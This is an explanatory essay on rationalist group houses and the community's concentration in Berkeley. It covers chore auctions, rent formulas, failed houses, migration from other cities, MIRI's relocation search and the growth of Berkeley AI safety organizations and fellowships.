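People who wanted to live together could not always move at the same time. In August 2013 members of the London group asked LessWrong for advice on starting a house, in a discussion titled *Rationalist households*. Someone from another group that was planning a house, evidently the one in Columbus, Ohio, replied that its members' leases ended at different times. Some people had to move right away, and one had a house to sell. Ten of the group's fifteen members already lived within walking distance of each other, which was good for the group but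 restricted the search to one neighborhood. The planners expected to need about a year. They had made a spreadsheet listing each person's lease date, price range, standard of cleanliness, firm requirements, such as room for a dog, and desired level of community.

### Dirt, debts and decisions

The most detailed advice to the Londoners came from someone with long experience of shared houses, who thought living together became difficult with more than three people. Another person said a chore wheel could raise the limit to about twelve, provided that anyone could ask anyone else to help with a chore. A third warned that a house of three might be dull, so people would go out for company and have even less reason to stay in. A larger house has more pairs of people who have to get along (three pairs among three people, 28 among eight and 66 among twelve), but it also has a better chance of someone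 being home and wanting to talk.

In the first adviser's experience, most quarrels were about cleaning. People differ in how much dirt they notice. One reader had shared a bathroom with a friend who kept losing his temper and scrubbing it himself, while the reader never noticed it was dirty. The reader wondered about using Beeminder, a service that charges people money when they miss their own goals. The adviser preferred to hire a cleaner, since a penalty works only on someone who has agreed to a standard, and with a cleaner nobody has to decide whose turn it is. This is a good solution for people who can afford it, and Friedman had reached the same one in Berkeley.

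Housemates were advised to have as few payments between them as possible. If one person pays for the gas, another for the internet and a third for groceries, everyone soon owes everyone else and the debts become hard to track. Several people recommended holding house meetings monthly or every two weeks. A small complaint can sound like an attack in the kitchen, but less so at a meeting, where it is part of the agenda. The adviser also wanted all agreements in writing, with a date for renegotiating them, because arguments tended to start when people no longer thought their agreements were fair.

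The former Milvia resident thought every house needed at least one "hero" to collect the rent, hire the maid and make sure meetings happened, and that this person should pay less rent. Another reader had never needed a manager, but guessed that as a house grows, people leave jobs undone because they assume a housemate knows better how to do them. The reader thought regular house meetings could overcome that. A third suggested giving the job to whoever paid the most, reasoning that this person had the most to lose. Under that arrangement, the tenant in the largest room would pay extra rent and also manage the house for free.

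The adviser's broadest claim was that friends often expect friendship to make rules unnecessary. Some of the adviser's best arrangements had been with near strangers, because nobody felt obliged to prove they were a good friend.

Another reader recommended "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an early 1970s essay about the women's movement by the American feminist Jo Freeman. Freeman argued that every group has a structure. If a group has no formal rules, a circle of friends ends up making the decisions, and the other members cannot challenge them because officially nobody is in charge. *Rationalist households* quotes a passage that gives her remedy, "the structure must be explicit, not implicit". She expected written rules to stop the circle of friends from controlling everything, but not to abolish it.

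The reader thought intelligent people were especially likely to make this mistake. They assume that everyone in the house has the same goals and skills, so see no need for a formal way to decide things or make someone leave. Freeman was writing about political groups, but the argument fits a house well. The person who found the place and deals with the landlord has power over the others, whether or not anyone gave it to them. A housemate who behaves badly is also much harder to remove than a guest at a meetup. None of the houses described here published its rules for removing a resident.

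Many of these methods were ordinary practice in shared housing, or later became so. For *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (2024), Santi Ruiz and Lydia You interviewed more than a dozen residents and leaders of group houses in the San Francisco area, most with no stated connection to LessWrong. Some houses had compulsory meetings with minutes, some tracked chores with points, and some had newcomers sublet a room for up to a few months before the residents voted on whether to keep them. The London discussion didn't mention trial periods, though they are the easiest answer to Freeman's problem of removing people, because the residents vote before the newcomer has given up another home.

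### A market for chores

Two LessWrong readers who lived with several other people during college wrote a program called Choron to assign chores. One of them described it years later in Particular Virtue's *Choron* (2019). The housemates agreed on a list of chores and how often each needed doing, then bid for each one in points. The lowest bidder got the chore and received the number of points in the second-lowest bid, which were taken equally from everyone else. This was meant to make people bid honestly, because someone who asked for more points than the fewest they would accept got nothing extra if they won, and might lose a chore they would have been glad to do.

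The weakness of the auction was that the losing bidders supplied the winner's points, so they could gain by bidding less than they really wanted for a chore. One housemate always bid 15 points to wipe the microwave, and the next-lowest bid was 50, so he would receive 50. The writer did not want the job but could bid 20, which would cut the housemate's reward to 20. In a house of seven, that would lower everyone else's tax from about 8 points to about 3. The only risk was that the housemate might bid more than 20, leaving the writer to wipe the microwave.

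The couple later found that their problem was a general one. A theorem that the writer attributes to the economist Leonid Hurwicz rules out any system that always gives each chore to the person who minds it least, never creates or destroys points, and gives nobody a reason to misstate their preferences. Printing new points instead of taxing people would not have solved the problem, because housemates would compare their totals and still have a reason to limit how many points the others earned.

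Work left out of the auctions caused more trouble than dishonest bidding. Nobody could predict how often the dishwasher would need emptying, so that job was not auctioned, and the man who usually did it grew resentful as others earned points for ordering groceries. The writer concluded that a points system is worse than none for people whose work it leaves out. The housemates solved the problem by auctioning the job of overseeing the dishwasher. Each bid included a fee for the overseer and a pot of points to be shared among everyone who emptied the machine that week, according to how often they did it. If the pot was too small to tempt anyone, the others could tell the overseer to empty it.

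The program also had ordinary problems. It could exempt people from tax while they were on vacation, and one man stayed exempt for about half a semester because nobody remembered to switch him back. Another received roughly 1,000 points for a shopping trip worth about 100. A third, who was seldom home, refused to take part, and his balance kept falling further below zero.

The writer was nevertheless delighted with Choron, and reported that the house stayed reasonably clean, there were few arguments, and people without cars no longer felt guilty about asking for a lift to the subway, because they could offer 20 points for it. In the London discussion, one of the developers reported about seven months of great success. But both accounts come from the people who built the program, and the other residents' opinions aren't on record. The writer also lived in the house full time for only a few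 months, and otherwise paid a quarter of the rent to eat and spend time there.

When the couple first announced the program on LessWrong, someone with long experience of shared houses doubted that a mechanism could fix the problem of chores. In his experience, chores got done only if each person treated them as their own responsibility and felt they were doing somewhat more than an equal share. The developers largely agreed that Choron needed housemates who already trusted each other. The program could show who was behind but had no way to make them catch up.

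### Splitting the rent at Milvia House

Rent is easier to divide than chores because the total is known in advance. The Milvia residents used a spreadsheet that accounted for each room's area, the number of people in it and the proportion of the rent that went toward common space, and allowed adjustments for particular rooms. The formula below is reconstructed from that short description, so the spreadsheet may have differed in detail.

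Suppose the rent is $4,000 and the residents assign 40% of it, or $1,600, to the common space. Four people share that space, so each owes $400 for it. The other $2,400 pays for 500 square feet of bedrooms, or $4.80 a square foot. If the person in room B manages the house, the group might take $150 off that person's rent and charge each of the other three $50 more.

| Room | Area (sq ft) | People | Private part | Common part | Rent | Rent with manager's discount |
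|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2 | $960 | $800 | $1,760 | $1,860 |
| B | 150 | 1 | $720 | $400 | $1,120 | $970 |
| C | 150 | 1 | $720 | $400 | $1,120 | $1,170 |

The two people in room A pay $880 each before the discount, less than the others, because they share a bedroom. The size of the difference depends on the share of the rent assigned to the common space, here 40%, which the residents have to choose. At 60%, room A would cost $1,840, or $920 per person, and the other rooms $1,080 each. Couples therefore have a reason to argue for a low percentage and single people for a high one, so it is best to agree on it before anyone knows who will get which room.

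The formula also ignores everything about a room except its size. If B gets the morning sun and C faces a noisy street, both still cost $1,120, and whoever lives in C will envy the person in B. The Milvia residents could correct for this by letting people bid and giving the room to whoever offered to pay the most extra.

*Robust Rental Harmony*, a calculator on the website of Andrew Critch, who taught at the 2011 boot camp, relies entirely on bids. Each housemate privately bids $0 for their least favorite room and lists how much more per month they would pay for each of the others. The calculator then looks for a division in which nobody would rather have someone else's room at its price, even if their preferences shift a little. Bids account for sunlight and noise better than measurements do, but the calculator does nothing to stop people from understating how much they like a room in the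 hope of paying less for it. The Milvia formula is cruder but harder to manipulate, at least before its bidding stage.

### Houses that failed

That attempt to start a London house never got past planning. Roughly ten people expressed interest, but one was in New Zealand and another only wanted to visit. The organizer later said the plan had stalled, partly because he had left London for university a month after posting. He had never intended to live in the house permanently, and he now thought someone who did should lead the search. The Londoners had collected excellent advice on running a house, but they had no "hero" to spend all day looking at listings.

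A group in Manchester moved in together a few years later. *The Craft & The Community*, a 2017 essay named after Yudkowsky's 2009 series, set out the group's plan and argued that Berkeley was too expensive and too reluctant to confront people. It quoted Arnold, who had seen residents of several group houses leave even after signing a lease, while those who stayed treated finding a replacement as their own job. The Manchester plan was stricter. Anyone who left this way without being in financial hardship would have to pay everything the contract required, or face a lawsuit and five years on a public "wall of shame".

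One tenant of the Manchester house reported on LessWrong that he had returned from a trip to find that his housemates had moved out, owing him about £3,000 in rent and bills. Only his name was on the tenancy agreement and the utility accounts, so he was responsible for the payments. He had also lost access to the spreadsheet that recorded who owed what.

A former housemate disputed the amount, blamed the tenant for damages, and argued that he might owe them thousands. The tenant replied that they had never contested the debt as it built up. He believed they mainly meant a period without hot water, for which he had offered £250 off. One housemate also wanted credit for a tip that had saved him £1,800 when he bought a house for the project, and they had already quarreled bitterly over how to decorate it. Each side accused the other of bad faith. The tenant had contacted one person's business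 partners and another's parents, which he defended as a way to protect his investment and shame people into paying.

Nobody independent examined the figures, so we cannot tell who owed what. The tenant had a strong argument that rent must be paid in full regardless of other grievances, because otherwise any housemate could invent a grievance to offset what they owed. But the arrangement was dangerous even among honest people, because one man carried all the legal risk and the group had apparently not agreed on who would settle a dispute over money. Putting everyone's name on the lease would have made it harder for the others to leave him with the debt, though it would not have prevented the quarrel.

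The tenant took the episode as proof that rationalist communities are unusually prone to this sort of thing. In another LessWrong discussion, a reader guessed that half of all rationalist group houses fall apart because of conflict, but admitted that houses where all goes well don't make good stories. A reader who knew many of the Bay Area houses strongly disagreed, saying that conflict there usually ended with one person moving out, and that plenty of houses closed amicably because their residents were young and single and their lives kept changing. Neither reader had counted, but the second knew the houses they were describing, while the first relied on remembered stories.

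## Why did the community gather in Berkeley?

The Singularity Institute had been in the Bay Area since February 2005, according to LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, but in 2009 and 2010 LessWrong readers who wanted to meet its staff went to Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley. Berkeley is across the bay, next to Oakland and a train ride from San Francisco. By the middle of 2013, the institute, CFAR, several group houses and a regular LessWrong meetup were all in Berkeley. The people who made these moves explained them only briefly, so the causes must be inferred mostly from the order of events.

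### From Santa Clara to downtown Berkeley

In *Bye Bye Benton November Less Wrong Meetup*, Jasen Murray announced that the Visiting Fellows program was moving from Santa Clara to Berkeley, but he did not say why he and his colleagues had chosen the city. Lucas Sloan was already holding meetups there, so Berkeley had a group of LessWrong readers before the program arrived.

By June 2011 the institute was renting two floors of a new three-story building near Ashby station in south Berkeley. It had an apartment at the top and a large open room at street level, where readers held that month's meetup. In *Berkeley monthly meetup June 11th 7:00 pm*, the organizer was delighted by the movable chairs and tables. In November 2012 the institute held a week-long workshop on the mathematics of safe AI at its Berkeley headquarters, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*.

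At the end of June 2013 MIRI, as the institute was now called, and CFAR took over a floor of a downtown office building. They had spent several months in an office on the outskirts that was much too small (MIRI, 2013). The new office was half a block from a train station and two blocks from the University of California's campus. MIRI hoped to get to know professors and students at the university, which it described as the best in the world for mathematical logic. The two organizations could also borrow each other's space, for example when MIRI held a workshop.

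These are good reasons to prefer downtown to the outskirts, but they don't explain why the institute had come to Berkeley more than two years earlier.

### Other reasons to be there

In about 2012, readers discussing the institute's salaries argued about the cost of the Bay Area. One suggested moving somewhere cheaper, because the staff mostly wrote essays and papers and the big donors could afford to fly. Another answered that nowhere else had so many potential donors and employees interested in AI, and that donors like to meet the people they fund in person. This reader cited the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. It began receiving multimillion-dollar gifts a year or two after moving from Florida to San Francisco, though such a popular site might have attracted them anyway.

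Software jobs drew individual readers to the region. In *Exploratory Visit to the Bay Area*, a reader who was thinking of moving quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's view that it was a mistake to live anywhere but the center of one's industry. One commenter warned that the Bay Area was several metropolitan areas with poor train and bus connections between them. Because an evening visit across the bay could take hours, people who worked in the region had a reason to live near their friends, but this doesn't explain why they chose Berkeley.

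Mountain View is the best comparison. It was close to the Silicon Valley jobs and had Tortuga and a weekly LessWrong dinner. Yet by the end of 2011 its group was meeting only every other week, and it never became the community's center. It had also lost the institute, which had a house in nearby Santa Clara until the fellows left. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that jobs were not enough to make a place the center.

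High rents kept people out of the Bay Area, but lower rents than San Francisco's may have drawn people to Berkeley. In *The rationalist community's location problem*, a 2020 discussion, one reader reported that rents in Seattle were 40% lower than in San Francisco and 20% lower than in Berkeley. If so, rents in Berkeley were about a quarter lower than in San Francisco. Another reader had lived in North Oakland for six years, in group houses or with a partner, and had paid more than $1,000 a month in only one of those years.

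Berkeley's housing also suited people who wanted to live six to a house and walk to each other's parties. Some residents looked at Moraga, a quiet town nearby, and found houses with about two bedrooms each, roughly five times as far apart as in Berkeley, on streets without sidewalks. Many American towns also prohibit unrelated adults from sharing a house, which would make most group houses illegal there.

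### How one arrival led to another

In *Berkeley visit report*, the organizer from Fort Collins, Colorado, recounts the four days she spent in Berkeley in 2012. She had asked Shannon Friedman to introduce her to people. She met Luke Muehlhauser, who talked with her friend about finance, and Julia Galef, who had come from New York to work with CFAR. A mathematician named Nisan, who ran the Berkeley meetup, shared his groceries with the visitors and guided them through the train system. Another mathematician moved out of his studio so that she could sleep there. On Saturday night they all went to a housewarming party in San Francisco, where she met Yudkowsky. About as many women as men attended, which was unusual for a gathering of LessWrong readers.

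By the end of the visit she had a place to stay whenever she came back, a friend to write with and a regular time to work online with her hosts. She did not move, but someone looking for a job or a room would have made the right contacts. Her experience wasn't typical, because Friedman had planned the visit around introductions, and a newcomer without such a host could not count on them.

Peter McCluskey (2013) wrote in *I've Moved*, a July 23 post on his investment blog, that he now lived in Berkeley, partly to be closer to CFAR and the interesting people associated with it. CFAR had then been in its downtown office for less than a month.

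Later cases fit the same pattern. A reader known as Vaniver moved from Austin, Texas, in October 2016 to work for MIRI, and wrote that only a job at an organization like MIRI would have brought him. A few months later, around the time of a New Year's party, Oliver Habryka, who had also come because of MIRI and CFAR, decided to rebuild the LessWrong website. Habryka thought he very probably would not have done so without knowing Vaniver socially. Vaniver was less sure, since he had done the groundwork in Austin and had been flying to CFAR reunions and solstices to see people.

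The only figures on the subject come from CFAR's 2017 report on its workshops, which Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area* quotes. Among participants with an "increase in expected impact", 29% had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the others. The figures confirm that the workshops brought people to the region, but they are poor evidence that moving made people more useful, because someone who took a job at MIRI would have had to move and would probably also have counted as having more impact.

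Little evidence supports the common claim that romantic partners drew people to Berkeley, and partners could also draw people away. One New York member wrote in 2018 that his wife and several of his best friends had come to him from the Bay Area.

By then newcomers hardly needed a reason to choose Berkeley beyond the fact that others had already chosen it. *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, a later post on the EA Forum, argues that the only reasons to gather in the Bay Area are the technology industry and its being a Schelling point, a place people choose because they expect others to choose it. This describes the hub's later growth better than its beginning. In 2010 there were few people in Berkeley to follow, and the institute's decision mattered much more.

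### Why not New York?

In 2011, Will Ryan urged readers to move to New York, which had the closest group of friends and, within two years, two large houses. But the people who wanted to work on the community's causes kept leaving. Murray had left for the institute in 2010, Galef followed, and Raymond Arnold moved some years after that. Organizations also moved to the Bay Area. Leverage Research, which hosted an East Coast megameetup in 2012, was in Oakland by 2013, and GiveWell, which evaluates charities, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February of that year.

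A few weeks later, New York got its own institution, MetaMed, a company that researched individual patients' medical problems. The Next Web (2013) reported that it opened on March 1, 2013, with $500,000 from a group led by the investor Peter Thiel. VentureBeat's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed brings personalized health care to the 1 percent* describes the company as based in New York, with rich private clients. Its leaders came from the community. MetaMed's *Our scientists, doctors & researchers* (2013) lists Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the New York group's organizers, as chief executive and Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, as chief science officer. Sarah Constantin was one of the researchers.

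MetaMed was a sizable organization by the community's standards. HealthWorks Collective's *If doctor's opinion isn't enough* gives its size as 20-some people. The Singularity Institute had only seven staff in late 2011, who regularly ate dinner together, according to *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity*. MetaMed meant that New York now had jobs that might keep the community there.

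But MetaMed failed. Mowshowitz wrote in 2018 that one thing it had tried to do, even if nobody intended it, was keep people in New York, and that the city lost several key members, including Constantin, because the company failed. MetaMed could keep people there only as long as it found enough customers to stay in business, while MIRI could survive on donations from people who believed in its cause.

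### What other cities lost

Mowshowitz thought Berkeley was actively destroying other communities. He wrote that most of the leading rationalists from New York now lived in Berkeley, and that their departure had caused the New York group to "outright collapse for years". More recently, the loss of two vital members had almost left the group without a meeting space. People from the Bay Area kept trying to recruit him or his wife, most recently the day before he wrote.

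He did not say when the collapse happened. New York still had regular meetups in late 2013 and held weekly ones in late 2017, so the worst years were probably in between. One member was much more cheerful in 2018. Since March the group had met several new people, found a penthouse to meet in and hosted a famous writer.

An organizer from Vancouver collected similar stories in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, the 2018 essay on which Mowshowitz was commenting:

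- Seattle lost at least six members in less than two years, including organizers. Its reading group, which had worked through all the Sequences, stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. The group recovered after it effectively merged with the local effective altruists.
- In Melbourne, a whole generation of members left for the Bay Area at once, many of them to work on existential risk. The group had been strong enough to start charities, companies and shared houses, and it survived.
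- Vancouver kept most of its members, because Canadians had trouble getting permission to live in the United States. Two had spent several months in the Bay Area in 2013 and came home with wonderful stories. The others went to CFAR workshops, returned just as excited, and then became depressed because they thought nothing like it was possible at home.

Much of this is secondhand, and the organizer asked people in Seattle and Melbourne to correct him. A commenter from Berkeley disputed the Vancouver story, writing that people in Berkeley felt the same slump after a CFAR workshop and that the thriving community people in Vancouver envied did not exist outside the workshops. The Seattle losses also came after AI safety funding had begun to arrive in Berkeley, so they are weak evidence about 2010 to 2013.

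The organizer mainly argued that Berkeley drew leaders away faster than local groups could train new ones, and that if enough groups collapsed, Berkeley would have nowhere to recruit. The argument is strongest for small groups, because a city where two people run everything loses half its leadership when one of them moves, while a community of 400 grows by only a quarter of one percent.

Another commenter thought the community should aim for a power law, with a few large groups, more medium ones and many small ones. In one common version, the second-largest group is half the size of the largest and the third is a third the size, so a hub of 400 people would be followed by groups of 200 and 133. A third commenter replied that one or two big hubs and many small groups is roughly what a power law looks like, and that surveys showed plenty of medium-sized groups. This commenter also disliked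 the word "raiding", since the people who moved had chosen to. The commenter who proposed the power law accepted the surveys but pointed out that they count a casual reader and a devoted organizer equally.

The departures hurt some of the people left behind. A man who hosted New York's meetups in his apartment quoted one of them, who regretted a decade of friendships with people who kept leaving and no longer wanted to be a "den mother" to newcomers who would leave too. The host still believed that most people heavily involved in the community would be happier if they moved to Berkeley.

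In *Changes in Community Dynamics* (2022), the Vancouver organizer wrote that he had changed his mind about much of his earlier essay. He had not organized a rationalist group for some years, but he had the impression that effective altruism now drove most of the migration and that rationalists elsewhere resented the migration less. He still worried about groups losing organizers faster than they could replace them.

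### Newcomers and REACH

People who moved to Berkeley could still end up lonely. LessWrong's wiki quotes a description of one Bay Area solstice whose theme turned out to be that people kept arriving in search of a community and not finding one. According to the description, they were all trying to get time with the same few well-connected people, and "everyone seems lonely and sad".

Newcomers to Berkeley often contacted a software developer who had lived in group houses there since 2015. The most interesting conversations took place at private events, usually in group houses, and she could not invite strangers to other people's homes. She could only offer to meet newcomers herself so that she could vouch for them. They rarely accepted, and she generally never heard from them again. She started a weekly meetup in CFAR's office, but guests had to get through a gate that was sometimes locked,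 a locked door and a locked elevator.

In March 2018 she rented the ground floor of a group house for $4,500 a month and opened the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH. The space had once been MIRI and CFAR's office, and was probably the room where readers had admired the movable chairs in 2011. It later became a café where rationalists held meetups. The community then converted it into four bedrooms, although it had few other semi-public places, and REACH made it semi-public again.

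She paid the first two months' rent herself. The Centre for Effective Altruism refused her a grant because her group had no track record and she had not defined success clearly enough. Supporters then pledged $2,500 a month in just over two weeks, but the landlord soon raised the rent to $6,000.

REACH usually had three to six events a week. In one week in April its founder counted 50 visits, and by May guests filled the two spare rooms about three-quarters of the time. She said she had missed some visitors and might have counted others twice. Her figures show that people wanted a place to go, but not how many were newcomers or whether they made friends.

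Some residents doubted that events in Berkeley were ever too full. In the comments on the Vancouver organizer's essay, one said it was hard enough to get people to come at all. Another replied that people competed for invitations, out of sight, before the event. If about 200 people live in an area and a host invites 50 to 100 of them to a party, at least half are left out, even if nobody is unkind. Many residents already had as many friends as they could keep up with, so they had little reason to meet new people, and each new arrival made it harder for the next to get in.

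### Houses on one street

By the summer of 2017, four group houses were on the same Berkeley street. The founder of one had started it two years earlier by inviting people she especially wanted to live with. She now hoped to build a neighborhood of private homes around a shared place, where someone might cook for whoever was hungry. She and her friends had first choice of four more houses, three of them next to the existing ones. The quoted rents worked out to about $1,030 to $1,100 per bedroom per month.

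Scott Alexander advertised the houses on his blog. He wrote that high rents had pushed a few hundred people in the Bay Area into group houses, which became the centers of social life and joint projects. He invited anyone who liked the idea to apply, but warned that while some people had found the community life-changingly good, others had found it disappointing and hard to get into. He thought living on the street might help, but made no promises. Advertising a house to strangers, rather than only inviting friends, gives some newcomers a way in, at least if they can afford the rent.

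In *The Craft is Not The Community* (2017), Sarah Constantin described Berkeley as "a haven for outcasts and a paradise for bohemians", whose real core value was tolerance of eccentric people. She thought it was good that such a place existed, but she distinguished its warmth and mutual support from the practice of better reasoning.

Others defended the hub for what people could achieve there. In the 2020 discussion, one reader agreed that the Bay Area was a terrible place to live in many ways, but argued that a programmer would move there more readily than to Phoenix, and that effective altruists could meet professors from Berkeley and Stanford. Vaniver thought that having everyone in one place made it easier to get work done, but that having a healthy group near every major university made it easier to recruit. He thought that if MIRI had been in Oxford all along, there would still have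 been groups in New York, Boston, Seattle and the Bay Area, and they might have been stronger.

Yudkowsky bet in 2009 that readers would achieve more if they lived near each other. Of all the places they lived, Berkeley came closest to being a test of this, but it wasn't a fair one, because the people who moved there were often the most ambitious to begin with.

MIRI considered leaving in 2020, with rural New Hampshire and the Toronto area as its main alternatives. In *Location discussion takeaways*, mingyuan (2020), who worked for MIRI but was giving a personal view, estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. By then they had jobs, leases, schools and friends there. When mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire.

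## How did the Berkeley concentration shape AI safety organizations?

For several months, MIRI expected to leave the Bay Area and considered moving to New Hampshire, though it did not go there. Many rationalists had moved to Berkeley to work for MIRI or be near it, so its search for a new location is a good test of how strongly the community tied AI safety organizations to the area.

### MIRI's search for a new home

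In the autumn of 2020, a MIRI employee advised readers of *The rationalist community's location problem* not to plan their moves on the assumption that MIRI would stay. In *Location discussion takeaways*, published that November, mingyuan argued that both MIRI and the community should stay, although given a magic wand, mingyuan would probably have moved everyone to Oxford.

The main argument was that nobody could remove one organization without disturbing the others. Anna Salamon worked for both MIRI and CFAR, and the LessWrong team relied on CFAR for much of its administration. mingyuan recommended Boston if the community had to leave California, and Oxford if it had to leave the country, because Oxford had a university, a long-standing group working on existential risk, and trains to London.

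The estimate that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area came from counting group houses. There were about 30 in Berkeley and eight in San Francisco. At five people each, they held 190, and mingyuan assumed that this was half the community, which gives 380. If two-thirds of the community lived in group houses, the total would be only 285. But the 2019 winter solstice sold nearly 300 tickets, and not everyone goes to a solstice, so 400 was a reasonable guess.

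Rob Bensinger, MIRI's communications lead, announced in May 2021 that MIRI was moving "with high probability". He explained in *MIRI location optimization and related topics discussion* that staff had spent hundreds of hours looking for a quiet campus where researchers could think unusually clearly. Their favorite sites were near Bellingham, a town of 90,000 between Seattle and Vancouver, and Peekskill, a town of 24,000 just over an hour by train from New York. Bensinger gave even odds between a place like these and a more ordinary office in a city such as Reno, Nevada, leaving almost no chance that MIRI would stay in Berkeley.

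Someone from Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, warned that Bellingham and Peekskill were both too far from a major city. They expected MIRI to have trouble hiring because a researcher with a working partner would need to find two jobs in the area. Other readers worried about dark winters in Bellingham and ticks in Peekskill. One person who was part of the planned move and had severe seasonal depression estimated a 40% chance of giving up on a home near Seattle within a year or two.

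MIRI then decided to stay unless a new reason to move came up. It had become less certain of its research strategy and didn't want to pay for a large move based on a guess about what MIRI would look like in two or five years. It also planned to let more of its staff work from other places, and its objections to its favorite towns had grown stronger.

MIRI stayed mostly because moving is much harder than staying put, which would keep an organization in almost any city. The friends and group houses that mingyuan wanted to protect were not among the main reasons it gave. MIRI thought it could build a new community elsewhere, and had even imagined starting a chain of rationalist communities along the railway from Peekskill to New York. The existing community may still have made moving harder, for instance because staff didn't want to leave their friends. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice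 to effective altruists, had already moved from the Bay Area to London, and Vaniver thought it was doing well.

### Which organizations came from the early community?

MIRI and CFAR were part of the community of 2010 to 2013. Most of Berkeley's other well-known AI safety organizations are much younger, and their links to that community vary widely.

| Organization | Founded | City | Documented link to the community of 2010 to 2013 |
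|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Berkeley, originally Atlanta | Ran the Visiting Fellows program and the 2011 camps |
| CFAR | 2011 to 2012 | Berkeley | Grew out of those camps |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | Berkeley, at the University of California | Andrew Critch, who taught at the 2011 boot camp, later did research there |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 2021 | Berkeley | Its founder, Paul Christiano, took part in the Singularity Institute's workshop of November 2012 |
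| Redwood Research | 2021 | Berkeley | None found |
| MATS | 2021 | Berkeley, with a program in London | None found |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2021, from a team formed in 2017 | Berkeley | Runs LessWrong |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Berkeley | None found |
| METR | 2023, from a team formed in 2022 | Berkeley | Indirect, since it began as part of ARC |

CHAI is a university research center, ARC works on theory, and METR tests what AI models can do. Redwood and FAR.AI do technical research, while MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Lightcone provides websites, offices and event space for the others.

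The earlier community influenced some organizations more than others. Without it, MIRI's camps would not have produced CFAR, and Lightcone would have had no LessWrong to run. Its link to CHAI is much weaker. Stuart Russell, coauthor of a standard AI textbook, founded CHAI at UC Berkeley, where he was already a professor, and it would probably exist even if no rationalists had lived nearby. Christiano's attendance at one workshop shows that he knew MIRI's researchers nine years before he founded ARC, but not that he would otherwise have chosen another career.

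A list of organizations in Berkeley also leaves out founders who considered the city and went elsewhere. It can show where the organizations that came to Berkeley got their people and ideas, but not how strongly the city attracted the founders who chose other places. It does not include the organizations led by Dario Amodei and Owain Evans, who hosted readers at MIT in 2008.

### From friends to fellowships

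In the early years, people mostly found work through others they already knew. The Singularity Institute hired former volunteers in 2011, and Oliver Habryka decided to rebuild LessWrong soon after Vaniver moved to the same city. Habryka's project became one of the field's main services. Lightcone Infrastructure lists the revival of LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, among its achievements. It also helped build the S-Process, a grantmaking method that distributed more than $80 million in five years.

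This is the best case of social ties in Berkeley leading to something large, but the people involved came from all over. In 2020 only two of the six members of the LessWrong team were American, and the other four were in the country on visas. In *Location discussion takeaways*, Vaniver wrote that this might mean either that getting good people into the United States was not so hard, or that a hub in Oxford would have attracted even more of them.

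CFAR turned this kind of recruitment into a program. In the summer of 2015 it ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program, about three weeks of training for people who might do MIRI's kind of research. From 2018 it worked with MIRI on a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). Participants discussed the dangers of advanced AI and practiced CFAR's reasoning techniques, and the organizers got to know potential hires. The workshops served a purpose for programmers similar to that of a few months in Benton House for the institute's volunteers, but each took less than a week.

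CFAR also recruited outside California. By 2020 it was running several workshops a year in Prague and training Czech instructors, so people could learn its methods without living in Berkeley. It later had less money and influence. In 2023 Ben Pace, one of Habryka's colleagues, listed CFAR among the organizations he valued that had closed or lost support.

Most newcomers now apply to a formal program. Constellation, a nonprofit research center in downtown Berkeley, offers several. Its Astra Fellowship pairs new researchers with senior advisers, and Constellation also helps run fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI. According to its job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*, dozens of past participants went on to safety work at METR, Redwood, the large AI companies or the American and British governments' safety institutes. Henry Sleight was an Astra fellow and built up MATS's London program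 before joining Constellation's staff.

Constellation's staff biographies show how much the route into the field has changed. Its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, previously worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Others came from Tesla, management consulting, civil rights law and the UK's AI Security Institute. None of the biographies mentions LessWrong, MIRI or CFAR. Friendships may still count for more than this suggests, since a short biography would not mention that somebody first heard of a job at a party, but people no longer need to know a rationalist to enter the field.

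In the summer of 2026, 27 people came to Berkeley for the first Generator Residency, a three-month program for people who want to support AI safety in roles other than research. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, they were helping new organizations, supporting university groups and building a directory of talent. Two of them were organizing fully funded three-day workshops for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety, which is close to what the Singularity Institute was doing in 2012.

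University groups have taken over some of the work that city meetups used to do. In the 2020 discussion, Vaniver pointed out that students expect to leave when they graduate, so a hub can recruit them without causing the kind of losses that damaged groups in New York and Seattle. Berkeley can therefore gather people who discovered the subject elsewhere. A student group may still collapse when its best organizer leaves, though at least one had survived several changes of leadership.

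### Lightcone's offices

Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. It was the main base for FAR.AI, for AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, and for Encultured, a company Critch had helped start. MATS also used it for its trainees. By mid-2022, around 40 people worked there in a typical week and 140 had access.

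Redwood was then running Constellation, which had begun as a second shared office nearby. Constellation hosted staff from MIRI, ARC, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, among others. It had no public application form, and Lightcone's admission criteria were hard for outsiders to understand. Members of either office could bring guests. Newcomers often needed an invitation from someone inside to enter these workplaces, as they had with the group houses.

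Lightcone announced in January 2023 that it would close its office, and held a farewell party there on March 24. Rent was $70,000 a month, or about twice that when the office had two floors, and food and drink cost another $35,000 a month. Habryka estimated that the office had cost about $3 million in total. Between 500 and 600 people had used it, including guests and people who came only for a party, so it cost about $5,000 to $6,000 per person.

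The office closed mainly because Habryka doubted the assumption he had built it on, and less because of money. He had assumed that the people working on AI safety and effective altruism were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping them work faster would be good. He had doubted this for some time, and his doubts grew much stronger after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and had committed fraud. Habryka didn't think the dishonesty at FTX was very unusual for the movement around it.

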